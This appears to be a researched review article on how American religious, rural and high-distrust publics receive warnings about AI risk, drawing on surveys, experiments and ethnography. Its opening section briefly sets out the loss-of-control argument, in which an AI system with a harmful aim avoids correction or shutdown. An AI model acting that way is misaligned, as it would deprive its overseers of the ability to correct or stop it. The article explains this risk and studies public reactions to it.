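# How Religious, Rural and Distrustful Communities Receive Arguments About AI Risk

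## The arguments, the audiences and how their reactions are measured

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some executives of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned the public that advanced systems could escape human control, help someone carry out a mass attack, or even end humanity. Many listeners have little confidence in scientists, technology companies or government, and many interpret events through religious teaching. Pollsters, political scientists and ethnographers have begun to record how these people respond. Support from such communities could broaden the warnings' base beyond the universities and technology firms where they began. That support could also make AI risk a partisan issue or tie it to conspiracy theories. Most of the evidence is American, and findings about churches, rural counties or distrust of government may not hold in other countries.

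### What the warnings claim

AI risk arguments are claims that AI may cause severe harm. The best known is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing their behaviour rule by rule, so nobody can be certain what aims a system has picked up. A system with a harmful aim would be more likely to achieve it if it avoided correction or shutdown. People can notice and repair the fault while they remain more capable than the system, but those who make the argument doubt that people could do so with a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

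In catastrophic misuse, the AI system obeys a person who wants to spread a disease or disable a power grid. Human extinction is the most extreme outcome of either misuse or a system that fails to obey. The risk of extinction reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed it beside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who had won a Turing Award for pioneering work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. The third, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed, so people inclined to doubt experts could see from the start that the experts disagreed.

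Three years later, the argument was appearing in ordinary political news. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Donald Trump resisted one because he feared China would gain an advantage.

Everyday worries about AI are different from the fear that it will cause human extinction. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 69% of American adults expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58% expected it to harm employment. In the spring, 38% had expected it to worsen household utility costs. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their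 household out* (2026) reports a poll in which 53% feared a job loss in their household. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Alden, Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. That could happen with AI that works exactly as its owners intend, so a campaigner who assumes Theusch accepts the extinction argument may be wrong.

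### Religious, rural and anti-institutional audiences

Religious audiences judge a new technology partly by scripture, doctrine or the word of their clergy. In the United States, much of the interest is in evangelicals, Protestants who stress conversion, the Bible's authority and spreading the faith. Catholics, Orthodox Christians, Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews and Muslims follow other teachings and authorities. Rural audiences live outside cities and suburbs, though pollsters often classify them more coarsely. Ipsos balanced the survey sample for *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) by metropolitan and non-metropolitan residence, which can count a farm on the edge of a metropolitan area as urban. Anti-institutional audiences, or high-distrust publics, have low confidence in government, science, the press or large companies.

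These groups only partly overlap. A Black Protestant in Detroit may distrust medical researchers because government doctors in the Tuskegee study left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A white evangelical farmer in Iowa may think that universities and newspapers look down on his faith. A secular vaccine sceptic in Oregon may believe that drug companies control the regulators. All three might turn off the television when the same AI scientist appears, but a pastor who could persuade the farmer would have no influence on the sceptic. Research on attitudes to AI in general is consistent with the idea that people become wary for different reasons. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, a 2025 paper that reviews earlier studies, cites one survey in which Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI system over a human provider, and other work linking political conservatism to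 distrust of AI.

Low trust is also too common to identify a fringe. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Distrust can also shift between groups. Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats about government regulation of AI in 2024, but Democrats were more doubtful by 2026, after the White House had changed hands. A fully anti-institutional audience is one that remains distrustful when the president changes and also distrusts scientists and journalists.

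### Alarm, belief, priority and policy support

A headline that Americans fear AI can be based on any of four different reactions. Alarm is general worry. Belief in a particular danger means thinking that a specific event, such as loss of control, may well happen. Priority is how a person ranks that danger against others. Policy support is approval of a specific measure, such as a law or a pause in development.

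Many people can be worried about AI while few have loss of control in mind. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, reported that 57% of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, then asked 1,515 of these people to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI weakens human abilities and connections. In the question-by-question results (Pew Research Center, 2025), 9% of these respondents wrote of AI taking over and 8% of having no control over it, which together amount to about one in ten American adults. Even this figure overstates concern about machines that resist correction, since the answers about control include one from a man in his sixties whose complaint was more about legislators, because he feared that society would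 be too slow to regulate.

However, unprompted answers record what comes to mind first. Only 9% of the same people named job loss, though majorities say it worries them when a pollster mentions it. Similarly, about a tenth of Americans raise loss of control unprompted, but when Ipsos suggested the idea in August 2025, 67% of adults agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences beyond human control.

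The priority people give a risk can differ from both. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue updated until January 2024, includes a March 2023 survey by the pollster Public First on seven dangers of the next 50 years. In that survey, 56% of respondents worried about AI, but it ranked sixth of the seven for worry and last as a possible cause of a breakdown in civilisation.

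A June 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in the same catalogue, shows that one person can consider AI risk a priority and still worry little about it. Of 2,407 adults, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but 68% said they worried about AI's negative effects in daily life "only a little bit" or not at all. Those shares add up to 127%, so at least a quarter must have given both answers. Politicians therefore can't assume that voters who call AI risk a priority are motivated by it.

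Many people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Attitudes to policy can also change while expectations about AI's impact stay the same. Between that survey and the next, four months later, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed at about four in ten.

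### What surveys, experiments and fieldwork can establish

With a random sample, pollsters can estimate how common an answer is and compare groups, but they learn much less about why people gave it. They may also miss people who avoid pollsters out of distrust, the group that matters most here. Of the panel members Pew invited in June 2025, 88% responded, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or dropped out of it, was 3%. Pew weights its results by party, education, past vote and other traits, but weighting cannot fully make up for the absence of people who distrust pollsters.

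In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages, or none, and then compare their answers. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute a clear difference between the groups to the message. The finding applies to one text, read once, usually on a screen. A sermon repeated every week, or a message that an opponent answers the next day, may affect people quite differently.

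Surveys taken before and after an event provide weaker evidence than experiments with random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most, with 60% raising them and none lowering them. But the attendees had chosen to come, and 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so their reactions are poor evidence of how a congregation that hadn't asked for the talk would respond.

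Ethnographers spend months or years with a community, attend its meetings and services, and interview people at length. They can learn what "control" or "Antichrist" means to the person using the word, whose advice that person takes, and which opinions people wouldn't share with a survey interviewer. But studying one congregation or county isn't enough to estimate a national percentage, and people may behave differently when an observer is present.

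Survey results depend heavily on wording. In April 2023 polls listed by AI Impacts, support for pausing AI development was 69% after YouGov showed respondents a message in favour of a six-month pause, and 58% in a follow-up with modified questions. Rethink Priorities presented arguments for and against, and 51% supported a pause on AI research. Answer scales matter as much. Public First offered six options for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100 and got a median of 15%.

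Some survey sponsors want a particular result. AI Impacts, which compiles surveys, flags several sponsors that may have an agenda and warns that some may decide whether to release a survey after seeing its results. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found that 70% of voters agreed with the extinction statement. A month earlier, Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of adults agreed, and YouGov had found 55%. The gap may be partly due to the difference between voters and all adults, and partly to the questions asked beforehand.

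Small subgroups are a more ordinary and probably more damaging problem. The Annenberg survey of summer 2026 had a margin of error of 3.5 points for its 1,320 respondents, but roughly ten points for the 157 who were independents. The margin would be slightly larger for a religious group that makes up a tenth of the population, so an eight-point lead for such a group in one poll may be noise.

Pollsters have no settled way to measure who is "religious". They can go by label (does the respondent call herself evangelical?), by attendance, or by agreement with a list of doctrines. Barna, a firm that specialises in polling about faith, defines practicing Christians as people who attend church regularly and call their faith very important. A man who calls himself evangelical but has not been to church in years would be counted in a poll that goes by label, but not among Barna's practicing Christians.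 Two polls of "evangelicals" may therefore describe different people, and a warning that spreads through sermons will reach only some of them.

### The national baseline and the 2023 poll

To judge whether a group is unusually worried, we need a national figure for comparison. In June 2025, 50% of American adults told Pew Research Center that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited, and 38% felt both equally. A year later, the figures were 52%, 9% and 37%, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has changed little since, except among adults under 30, among whom it has kept rising. The question is about AI in daily life, so the 52% figure doesn't show how many people expect a catastrophe.

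In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 adults whether AI could threaten humanity. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported that 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Among people who had voted in 2020, 70% of Donald Trump's voters agreed, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. Among evangelicals, 32% agreed strongly, compared with 24% of other Christians. Business Insider described Trump supporters and Christians as the most concerned.

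That summary went further than the figures supported. Reuters compared evangelicals only with other Christians, so its story doesn't show whether Christians worried more than people without a religion. It gave only the "strongly agree" answers for the two groups and did not say how Ipsos had identified evangelicals. The question was also loaded. According to Ipsos's summary, quoted by AI Impacts, respondents judged whether AI's "uncontrollable effects" could be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk. The national result is better supported than the comparisons. In August 2025, according to Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*, 58% feared that AI could risk the future of humankind and 20% disagreed.

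Still, the 2023 pattern suggests that conservative and strongly religious Americans, whom a scientist might expect to be the hardest to persuade, may be the readiest to believe that AI endangers humanity. If this hypothesis is right, evangelicals and rural conservatives should stand out again in later and larger surveys. They should worry about loss of control or extinction, not just about jobs and children, and they should keep worrying when leaders they trust take the opposite side. There is already reason to doubt the last of these predictions. In September 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view, although a person can think AI is moving too fast without believing that it threatens humanity.

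## End-of-world beliefs and the response to AI danger

Evangelicals may have stood out in the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll because many of them already expected the world to end. People who have heard for years that history is approaching its final crisis can find catastrophe plausible without a computer scientist's argument. But the same belief could also make a warning less effective, since regulating a technology company may seem pointless if God has already fixed the end. Their response to an AI risk argument may therefore depend on who or what they think will cause the end.

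Psychologists used to ask mainly whether people thought the end of the world was near. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) divided this belief into five parts and tested how they related to people's reactions to global dangers. Nearly a third of the Americans in its main survey expected the world to end within their lifetime. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten adults thought the end times had begun, but only 10% expected Jesus to return during their lifetime.

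Matthew Billet, the psychologist who led the 2026 study, explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people who give these answers mean human extinction, others mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others picture a comet or solar flare destroying the planet. Some of those who expect a transformation think a utopia will follow.

### The five parts of the belief

The researchers developed their 25-item questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, in six pilot studies with 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. In mid-2025 they gave it to 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. They preregistered this main survey, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to present a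 pattern they found in the results as one they had expected.

Each participant then read about one randomly chosen category of risk from the five used by the World Economic Forum: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) lists the actions as devoting 10% of US economic output to the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the current government.

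| Part of the scale | What it measures | What a high score went with |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Higher perceived risk and more support for extreme action |
| Human (anthropogenic) cause | Whether human actions will bring it about | Higher perceived risk |
| Divine (theogenic) cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Less support for extreme action |
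| Personal control | How much influence the person has over it | Higher tolerance of risk and more support for extreme action |
| Good or bad | Whether the outcome will ultimately be good | Higher tolerance of risk and more support for extreme action |

The evidence on the belief that humans will cause the end of the world is clearest for perceived risk, the only outcome that Petrova (2026) links to it in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. *Apocalypse now?*, UC Irvine's summary of the study, reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it also supported more extreme action. The summary doesn't separate the two beliefs there, so the extra support might come mostly from the belief that the end is near.

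StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in perceived risk and 16% of the variation in tolerance of risk. The first figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is sizeable for a survey of attitudes. The beliefs ranked near the top of the predictors the researchers compared, which included political orientation, personal experience of risk and community norms. But they do not account for the other 85% of the variation in perceived risk, so they cannot reliably predict how one person will view a danger.

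Religious groups differed most over God's role. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five parts. Evangelicals also scored high on divine cause and a good outcome, and they scored highest among the Christian groups on both of these and on closeness. Nonreligious participants scored lowest on closeness and divine cause, but about the same as everyone else on human cause. Most participants of every background agreed that humans would play a role in the end of the world.

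Older participants generally held these beliefs less strongly, but this was not true among evangelicals, and older Muslims appeared to hold them more strongly than younger ones. These results give campaigners no evidence that apocalyptic belief is dying out with an older generation of churchgoers.

### Two believers hear the same warning

Suppose Karen and Paul both expect the world to end within twenty years. Karen is not religious and thinks people will destroy civilisation with weapons or machines they can't control. Paul is an evangelical who expects the end to come when God has planned it, whatever people do. Both read an article that warns of a superintelligence escaping human control and calls on the government to spend a tenth of GDP on preventing it.

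Karen and Paul score the same on closeness, so it can't explain any difference in their reactions. It should incline both of them to see the danger as severe and to favour drastic measures. Karen's belief in a human cause should raise her estimate of the danger further. The spending also makes sense to her, because if people could end the world by building a machine, they could also choose not to build it. Paul may find the article just as frightening, but his belief in a divine cause should reduce his support for the spending. In a poll, he could agree that AI threatens humanity and still oppose the plan to stop it.

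Some Christian teaching gives Paul further reason to react this way. Pew found that 20% of American adults held a premillennial view, in which conditions on Earth get worse until Jesus returns, and 3% held a postmillennial view, in which a long period of peace and improvement comes first. A premillennialist might see a disaster caused by AI as one more sign that events are unfolding as expected, while a postmillennialist would have more reason to see it as a setback that Christians ought to prevent.

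Paul could also object to the remedy. Billet points out in the UC Irvine release that beliefs about the mark of the beast, which identifies the followers of an evil power in the Book of Revelation, have undermined COVID-19 vaccination. A believer could fear a powerful AI regulator in the same way. The investor Peter Thiel has lectured on the danger of an Antichrist who wins power by promising safety from technology.

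However, the example varies only the cause of the end, while real evangelicals and nonreligious people differ in several ways. Paul probably also thinks that the end will be good, which was associated with more support for extreme action. His sense that the end is close also makes him more likely to support such action, while his belief in a divine cause makes him less likely to. Without knowing which influence is stronger, we can't predict that evangelicals as a group will oppose strict controls on AI.

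Believers can also accept both Karen's explanation and Paul's. The scale measures human and divine causes separately, so one person can score high on both. Many evangelicals and Muslims probably do, given how widely participants accepted a human role. A person who thinks God works through human choices might see restraint in building AI as a duty rather than as interference with God's plan.

### How well the findings apply to AI

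The researchers divided the 1,409 participants among five categories of risk, so only about 280 judged technological risk. In a group that size, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 0.12 in either direction, so a weak relationship would be hard to tell from none. If the six religious groups were of equal size, about 47 people in each judged technological risk, and chance could shift a correlation within one group by almost 0.3. The technological category also combined AI with disinformation, so a participant who rated it as severe may have been thinking of fake videos rather than a machine that resists shutdown. The study is therefore much better evidence about global risks in general than about loss of control.

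The extreme actions also go far beyond what most AI campaigners propose. Ten percent of American economic output is roughly $3 trillion a year. A person might reject that, and martial law too, but accept a law that requires companies to test their systems before release. Scores are also harder to interpret among people with high distrust. Someone who hates the government might reject martial law, which gives it more power, but welcome a revolution, which would remove it. That person would get a middling score despite holding two strong opinions.

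The researchers could assign risk categories at random, but they couldn't assign beliefs about the end of the world, so the results are correlations. The influence may run the other way. A woman who reads every week about AI systems misbehaving may come to think that the end is near and that humans will cause it. A third factor could also produce both the beliefs and the responses to risk. Some of these explanations are less likely because the patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, and checked whether religious fundamentalism or a conspiratorial outlook could explain them. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that the researchers didn't test the relationship with risk in Canada, so the evidence comes from only one country.

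People who thought the end of the world would be good showed more support for extreme action, and the relationship remained after controlling for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. This puzzled the researchers, who might have expected people who welcome the end to do nothing to delay it.

One possible explanation is that these people picture the end as renewal rather than destruction. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (2026), a paper on religion and climate attitudes, describes research on mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal. It calls the wider evidence on eschatology and climate attitudes mixed. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. People who expect to take part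 in a great struggle may well be willing to act in it.

A second explanation is that overthrowing the government, one of the listed actions, might appeal to people who want the present order to end as well as to people who want to prevent a disaster. In that case, some of the "support for extreme action" wouldn't be support for prevention. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, which could contribute to the results. They would appear to welcome the end, tolerate the risk and support drastic action against it. This tendency can't fully explain the results, because belief in a divine cause went with less support for action.

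Earlier studies came closer to testing how people react to a warning. In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) gave participants an article that predicted the end of humanity. In two studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people without that belief. The researchers concluded that this belief protects people psychologically against the thought of humanity's end. If the same is true of warnings about AI, Paul may accept a forecast of extinction more calmly than a secular neighbour who doesn't expect an afterlife.

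Three further studies by Lifshin and colleagues complicate this. When people who believed in a soul thought about symbolic immortality, which means living on through, for example, one's children, nation or work, they became more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. A speaker who opens by asking a congregation to think of their grandchildren might therefore make some of them less willing to believe the warning. These findings don't justify redesigning a campaign, but they are a reason to test an appeal before using it widely.

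People may also not do what they tell researchers they would support. A University of Michigan project measured an "apocalyptic mindset" with five questions about how dark the future looks and whether society can solve its problems, and found that more pessimistic people participated less in politics. This doesn't contradict the findings of Billet and colleagues, because the scale measures pessimism about America's future rather than belief in the end of the world. Still, a campaign can't assume that alarmed people will call their representatives.

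An older poll gives more reason for caution, because some people who agree that the end is near may enjoy the idea more than they believe it. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an international Ipsos survey from May 2012 in which 8% of people said the apocalypse would come that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay.

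### Singler's fieldwork among people who expect an AI apocalypse

Questionnaires record what people agree with at one moment, but not how often a belief comes to mind or what triggers it. The anthropologist Beth Singler looked for these patterns in two communities, neither of them a church, that expected AI to transform human life or end it. She studied one at a conference in Britain and the other online, and presented the results in 2018.

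A philosophical society founded by undergraduates organised the two-day conference. Fifty or sixty people came on the busier day, most of them young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering. Many were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as suffering and death. One speaker argued that they had an urgent moral duty to phase out suffering, and that writing journal articles was not enough. Singler joined a discussion group for newcomers and suggested that the society's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about God, which the others strongly denied.

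Singler's other case was LessWrong, a web forum about improving human reasoning, where users regularly discuss AI safety. In a 2016 survey of its users, 84% of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views. Singler mostly read discussions there without joining in. She focused on a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010. Roko argued that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish anyone who had known it could exist and hadn't helped create it. If so, reading the argument would put a person in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Some users compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite. Others said they had heard something like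 it at Sunday school.

Singler calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety". She looks for moments when people express fear, describes the forms the fear takes, and interprets them through the group's stories and culture. She argues that AI in particular disturbs people because they sense a mind where they don't expect one. She adapted this idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as matter out of place.

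This approach picks up things that the End of World Beliefs Scale would probably miss. The transhumanists would score high on expecting a good outcome, but Singler found that their hope grew out of distress about present life. Most LessWrong users would score near the bottom on belief in a divine cause, though some were frightened by an all-powerful judge who hands out eternal punishment. She also looked at how the fear affected people's decisions. In 2018, one person who took Roko's argument seriously wrote on Twitter that they would choose not to have children.

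But Singler's study is a poor guide to how a congregation or a farming town would react, because her subjects were secular, mostly educated, and already absorbed in AI. They were more like the communities where many AI risk arguments developed than the audiences campaigners now hope to reach. Reactions to Roko's argument are also weak evidence of how people would receive the argument about loss of control, which involves no punishment and no demand to help build the AI.

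### Geraci's thesis and the charge of secular prophecy

Singler drew on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who argues that some of the best-known AI forecasts share the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He calls this way of thinking "Apocalyptic AI". His main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both predicted that machines would soon surpass human intelligence and that people would keep up by merging with them.

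In the apocalypses Geraci has in mind, such as the Book of Revelation, believers suffer in a corrupt world until God overthrows it, creates a perfect one and raises the righteous in new and glorified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, the corrupt world corresponds to biological life, in which people suffer because they learn slowly and die. Computing then transforms the world, and people escape death by copying their minds into machines. An essay from the Social Science Research Council that cites Geraci's work adds that in both kinds of story, a period of upheaval is a necessary step towards paradise.

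Geraci's thesis is mainly about people who look forward to advanced AI and applies less neatly to those who warn against it. Those who warn do predict a sudden break in history and call on everyone to act before it comes. But they don't promise that the righteous will be saved, and most would be relieved to be wrong.

Critics often conclude from this resemblance that AI warnings are false. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) places the warnings in a long tradition of doomsday cries about supposedly dangerous advances. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) responded to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, who had said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It compared his claim to Paul Ehrlich's 1970 prediction of mass starvation and President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil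 reserves by the end of the 1980s.

This inference is flawed because a true forecast and a false one can have the same structure. One man may predict a flood because the story of Noah moved him, and another because he has measured the river. Both say that disaster is coming and that people must prepare. We have to look at the river to find out whether either is right. Geraci's thesis may help explain why a forecast attracts people, but it can't show whether the forecast is correct.

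The record of failed predictions deserves more weight than the resemblance to religion. It is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, especially from anyone who names a date. But Ehrlich's and Carter's forecasts about food and oil failed because farmers and oil companies found ways to produce more, not because the forecasts resembled biblical prophecy. The record of extinction predictions will also always look reassuring, because nobody would survive to record one that came true. The Oxford Uehiro Centre essay offers a better test. It contrasts believers in the Mayan date with climate scientists by asking how the forecasters gather evidence and whether they act as if they believe what they say.

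*Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) argues that for nearly all of Western history, virtually everyone thought humanity was indestructible. Christians who expected the end of the world didn't expect humanity to end, because they believed God would raise and judge people. Paul, the evangelical in the earlier example, might find it easy to believe that AI will bring terrible suffering or serve an evil ruler, but hard to believe that it will leave nobody alive. A campaigner who insists on extinction could fail to persuade him for doctrinal reasons, even though he already thinks the world is about to end.

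## American Protestant churches

American Protestants have told pollsters a good deal about their fears of AI, most of which concern religion. They worry that a chatbot will misread the Bible, take over the pastor's role or weaken people's faith. Church surveys have included little about loss of control or extinction. The best evidence of views on those risks comes from a few public letters and denominational statements, which show what religious leaders were willing to sign but are much weaker evidence of what their congregations believe.

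### Hope and worry among practicing Christians

Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. It published the general results in *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* and the answers about religion in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*.

| Answer | All adults | Practicing Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
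| AI is improving my life | 53% | 66% | 59% |
| AI is making the world a better place | 53% | 62% | 55% |
| AI is a threat | 57% | 57% | 72% |
| Concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture | 74% | 83% | 94% |
| Concerned about AI acting as a replacement for God | – | 65% | 79% |
| Concerned about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | – | 72% | 63% |
| Would trust AI with my spiritual growth | – | 48% | 12% |

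Barna found that practicing Christians were more hopeful about AI than adults in general, but no more likely to call it a threat. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, that strongly religious Americans are unusually alarmed. It doesn't refute that idea, because Barna's category isn't limited to evangelicals, who could be more worried than the group as a whole. Pastors were more likely to call AI a threat, and their 15-point lead is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size.

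Barna also combined the answers into two scores, one for opportunity and one for risk. Among practicing Christians, 19% scored high on both, compared with 10% of non-practicing Christians and 7% of people with no faith. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, concluded that the more religiously engaged people are, the more they see AI as both promising and problematic. But 53% of practicing Christians scored low on both, according to Movieguide's *What Do Christians REALLY Think About AI?*. Since 57% had called AI a threat, at least 10% of practicing Christians must have done so and still scored low on risk. Barna evidently required more than agreement for a high score, so the 19% hold fairly strong views about both the opportunity and the risk.

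Age may explain some of the pattern. About a fifth of millennials and 18% of Generation Z also scored high on both, but only 2% of baby boomers did. Barna suggests that age and exposure to AI may matter as much as religious engagement. Comparing believers and nonbelievers of the same age would help separate the effect of religion from that of age.

Barna's partner in this research, Gloo, sells technology to churches. Christian Today's *Christians more likely to use AI at work than non-Christians* reports that more than 38,000 churches are on its platform. In Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024), a Gloo executive, Brad Hill, said believers had "a moral imperative" to understand how they might use AI for good. Gloo benefits if pastors conclude that their members already like AI and want guidance on it, so the positive figures call for some caution. The worrying figures do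 too, because a pastor who fears that ordinary chatbots misread the Bible might prefer a product made for churches.

The larger difficulty is that Barna's respondents could have taken "threat" to mean a threat to their jobs, their children, their church or the survival of humanity. When Pew let Americans explain in their own words why they rated AI's risks as high, most didn't mention loss of control, and there is no obvious reason to think churchgoers would differ.

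### Scripture, pastors and faith

The answers about religion are easier to interpret, though they seem to conflict. Nearly half of practicing Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, and 34% agreed that its spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Yet 73% were concerned that people would lose their religious faith because of AI. Copeland called the combination "genuinely confounding". It makes more sense if people are judging themselves and others separately. A woman may be sure that she can use a chatbot sensibly to plan her Bible reading, but much less sure that her nephew would use one sensibly.

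In earlier research cited in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Karatas and Cutright found that thinking about God made people more willing to follow an AI system's recommendations, which gives some reason to expect religious people to accept advice from machines. But in a 2024 American Bible Society survey of about 2,500 people, 68% doubted that AI could help them with spiritual practices, and people who read the Bible less and had weaker ties to a congregation were more optimistic. In late 2025, however, Barna found that practicing Christians trusted AI more than non-practicing Christians did in almost every area of life. The two organisations asked different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Churchgoers may also have become used to AI.

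Pastors are wary of AI, but few want it to stay silent about the Bible. Mbah, in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*, reported in November 2026 that six in ten pastors wanted AI to explain the main interpretations of a disputed passage without choosing one, compared with only 26% of practicing Christians. Another 26% of practicing Christians wanted AI to identify the best or correct interpretation, compared with 10% of pastors. Pastors seem to be worried about who settles questions of doctrine. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the share of pastors using AI to write or edit sermons had risen from 12% in 2024 to 24%, although 71% expressed hesitation.

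*Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. Lifeway Research, which belongs to a Southern Baptist publisher, conducted it between 2 and 7 September 2025. It found that 61% agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity," including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. Lifeway counts people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agree with four statements: that the Bible is their highest authority, that they should encourage others to trust in Jesus, that only his death could remove the penalty of their sin, and that only those who trust in him alone receive eternal salvation.

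This gap resembles the one in the 2023 poll, where evangelicals were more likely than other Christians to agree strongly that AI could threaten humanity. But Lifeway asked about Christianity rather than humanity, so a respondent could agree because he dislikes people confessing to a chatbot, even if he believes AI will never hurt anyone. People who hold most firmly to evangelical doctrine would probably also worry more about the influence of television or social media on Christianity, so some of the gap may have little to do with AI.

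In the same month, Lifeway Research telephoned 1,003 Protestant pastors for *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and asked which concerns they had about using AI tools for ministry. The most common answers were that AI content must be edited on the assumption that it contains errors (84%), that it is hard to make sure the tools use only reliable sources (81%) and that the programming may contain biases (76%). A smaller majority (55%) chose the theological objection on the list, that God has always shared his Word through people and AI isn't a person. Loss of control was not among the options, which is part of the reason catastrophe features so little in these results.

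Surveys suggest that AI risk arguments may be hard to spread through sermons. Lifeway found that 42% of churchgoers would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI and 43% would not. About a third of practicing Christians told Barna they would welcome their pastor's guidance on AI, but only 12% of pastors felt comfortable teaching about it, according to Christianity Daily.

### Black Protestants

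Much less is known about Black Protestants, and most of it comes from breakdowns of the Lifeway surveys. Black churchgoers were more likely than white ones to be interested in hearing a sermon about AI (51% to 39%). Black pastors were less likely than white pastors to say they were ignoring AI (6% to 20%). They were also less likely to select several of the concerns, including unreliable sources (67% to 82%) and people failing to disclose their use of AI (49% to 63%). Lifeway found no meaningful difference in concern about biased programming, though one might expect Black pastors to worry about it more.

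These results are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that a history of abuse by doctors and officials makes Black churches suspicious of AI. A person may distrust an AI system that a hospital or police department uses but be comfortable with one that suggests hymns. Even on policing, the evidence is mixed. A 2023 study by Schiff and colleagues, which *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* also reviews, found no difference between Black and white respondents in trust in predictive policing.

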